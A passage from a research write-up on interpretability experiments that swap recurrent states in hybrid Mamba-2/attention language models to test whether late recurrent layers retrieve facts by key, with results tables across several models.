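A variant of the crossed transplant suggested that these layers can do a lookup themselves. The researchers took the donor's vector from just below the last attention layer and inserted it just above that layer in the recipient, so that no attention layer could use the key. The key effect disappeared when the answers were numbers. When the answers were places, an effect of 0.42 logits remained, but it disappeared when the researchers held the outputs of the five Mamba-2 layers at their usual values.

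Two of those layers, 42 and 44, mattered most. Holding both fixed reduced the effect to 0.11. Restoring their outputs from another donor with the same key but a different answer brought it back to 0.41, while restoring them from a donor with a different key gave −0.04. The pattern held for a new set of stories with different wording, although the effect there started at only 0.13.

### Writing a different fact into the state

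A layer's output depends on both its state and its input, so these tests don't show that the fact came from the state. The memory swap isolates the state. Replacing a Mamba-2 layer's state changes the values stored under its keys but not the query that reads them. The researchers therefore wrote two extra prompts that use the same words and differ only in where Alice and Bob are.

| | Test prompt | Control memory | Exchanged memory |
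|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (owns the ball) | Garden | Garden | Kitchen |
| Bob | Kitchen | Kitchen | Garden |
| Carol (owns the cup) | Hall | Hall | Hall |
| Question | Where is the ball? | Where is the cup? | Where is the cup? |
| Right answer | Garden | Hall | Hall |

They ran the test prompt twice. At its final token, they replaced the states of all recurrent layers above the last attention layer, using states from the control prompt in one run and from the exchanged prompt in the other. The question, the final token, the short convolutions' inputs and the residual stream entering these layers still came from the test prompt.

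If the layers look up Alice in their state, the kitchen should gain in the exchanged run. If they only repeat the answer to the prompt that produced the state, the hall should gain. The researchers required the kitchen to gain on both the hall and the garden. Writing $\Delta\ell$ for a place's logit in the exchanged run minus its logit in the control run, the score against the test prompt's own answer is

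$$\sigma = \Delta\ell(\text{kitchen}) - \Delta\ell(\text{garden})$$

and $e^\sigma$ is the factor by which the exchange multiplies the odds of the kitchen against the garden. Nemotron-H-8B averaged 0.98, a factor of 2.7.

| Model | Recurrent layers after attention | Kitchen against garden | Kitchen against hall | Stories where kitchen gained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 5 | ×2.7 | ×2.0 | 100% |
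| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4 | ×1.7 | ×1.5 | 99% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 8 | ×1.5 | ×1.4 | 99% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 4 | ×1.3 | ×1.2 | 91% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 4 | ×1.0 | ×1.0 | 27% |
| Nemotron-H-47B | 5 | ×1.0 | ×1.0 | 27% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 2 | ×1.0 | ×1.0 | 40% |

By chance, the kitchen would gain on both other places in about a third of stories, so the last three models show no effect. In the first four models, the result also held on 200 new stories written as a single paragraph, with factors between 1.1 and 3.0.

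The control memory tests whether the layers just repeat the answer to the cup question. Installing it didn't make "hall" more likely in three of the four models, and the small increase in Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 cancels out of the scores. Another control left Alice in the garden and swapped Bob's and Carol's places. In Nemotron-H-8B, this changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06, so the effect depends on changing the fact needed to answer the question, not just on changing the state.

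### Following the key when the rows change

In the swap, the exchanged prompt kept the facts in the same order, so the kitchen was stored both under Alice and in her row. Retrieval by row would therefore have given the same result as retrieval by key. To distinguish them, the researchers moved the facts to different rows in the exchanged prompt. Alice was still in the kitchen, but her old row now held a third location.

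Alice's place gained on the place in her old row by a factor of 1.9 in Nemotron-H-8B and 1.4 in Granite 4.0-H-Small. It gained more in 98% of the stories in each model. The place in the old row gained slightly on the garden, by factors of 1.3 and 1.1, so position may have a small influence. The researchers didn't run this test on the other two models.

In at least some hybrids, the recurrent state works as a searchable memory. While reading the facts, the layers stored a place under a person, and a later query for that person retrieved the place, even though the question never mentioned her. The replacement states came from ordinary prompts that the same model had read. This avoids a weakness of direct edits such as Wang and Reid's, which often made the model output the edited concept instead of the answer that depends on it.

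### Why the model's answer stays the same

Raising the kitchen's odds doesn't necessarily change the answer, because attention has already put the garden several logits ahead by the time the residual stream reaches the last recurrent layers. If the garden leads by four logits, it is about 55 times as probable as the kitchen, and multiplying the kitchen's odds by 2.7 still leaves the garden about 20 times as probable. Kale and colleagues report that the swap didn't change the ranking in ordinary runs, though their accuracy check on Nemotron-H-8B shows a small difference of about 3 points between the exchanged and control memories.

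They also repeated the swap with the last attention layer's update left out at the final token, so the garden no longer had that lead. The share of stories in which the kitchen was the top answer then rose by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H-8B and 11 in Granite 4.0-H-Small, but only 4.4 in Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 and 1.4 in Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. The lookup therefore doesn't go through that attention layer. Even without the competing answer, the recurrent memory determined the result in only a minority of cases, and the models never run this way in normal use.

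The layers above the last attention layer also contribute little to ordinary accuracy. Replacing their final-token outputs with averages lowered Nemotron-H-8B's accuracy by 2.5 points, compared with 7.6 points for five earlier recurrent layers. The swap shows what the late layers can do with the contents of their state, but not that the model needs them to answer the question.

This is compatible with Afendulev and colleagues' finding that hybrids return no correct dictionary values from recurrent memory alone. They concluded that the state is not an addressable memory, but they counted only correct answers, so a lookup too weak to produce the top answer would score zero. The memory swap contradicts their general conclusion, though not their practical point that attention determines which value the model reports. The swap experiment did not test long documents, since each story had only 17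 facts.

### Models and answers without the effect

RecurrentGemma-9B may fail because its recurrent layers keep a vector and update each entry separately, so they store no key-value products for a query to search. An output gate can still select some entries over others, but that is a much cruder form of retrieval.

Architecture doesn't explain the other two failures. Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 have Mamba-2 layers after their last attention layer, answer the questions more accurately than Nemotron-H-8B, and passed the same technical checks. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 shows the effect even though NVIDIA made it by pruning and distilling Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. A shared architecture and training corpus therefore don't determine whether a model uses its late recurrent layers this way.

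This might be because training encouraged some models more than others to use recurrent memory. Lee and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning makes hybrids rely more on attention, while adding a loss term makes them use the recurrent state more. Nobody has tested whether that loss creates or strengthens lookups after the last attention layer.

The swap's effect also depended on the kind of answer. When Nemotron-H-8B had to return a room number instead of a place, the swap had no effect, although the model answered these questions more accurately (86% to 88%, against 68% to 71% for places). Each room number took three tokens and each place took one, so the researchers tried numbers that fit in a single token. The factor was still only 1.01, and number words such as "four" gave 1.04. In Granite 4.0-H-Small, the swap did affect numeric answers, but the factor was about 1.07, compared with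 1.7 for places.

So the length of the answer doesn't explain the difference. The researchers couldn't run the opposite test, with place names that take several tokens, because their method needs candidate answers that differ only in the last token. It is still unknown what properties a value needs for these layers to retrieve it.
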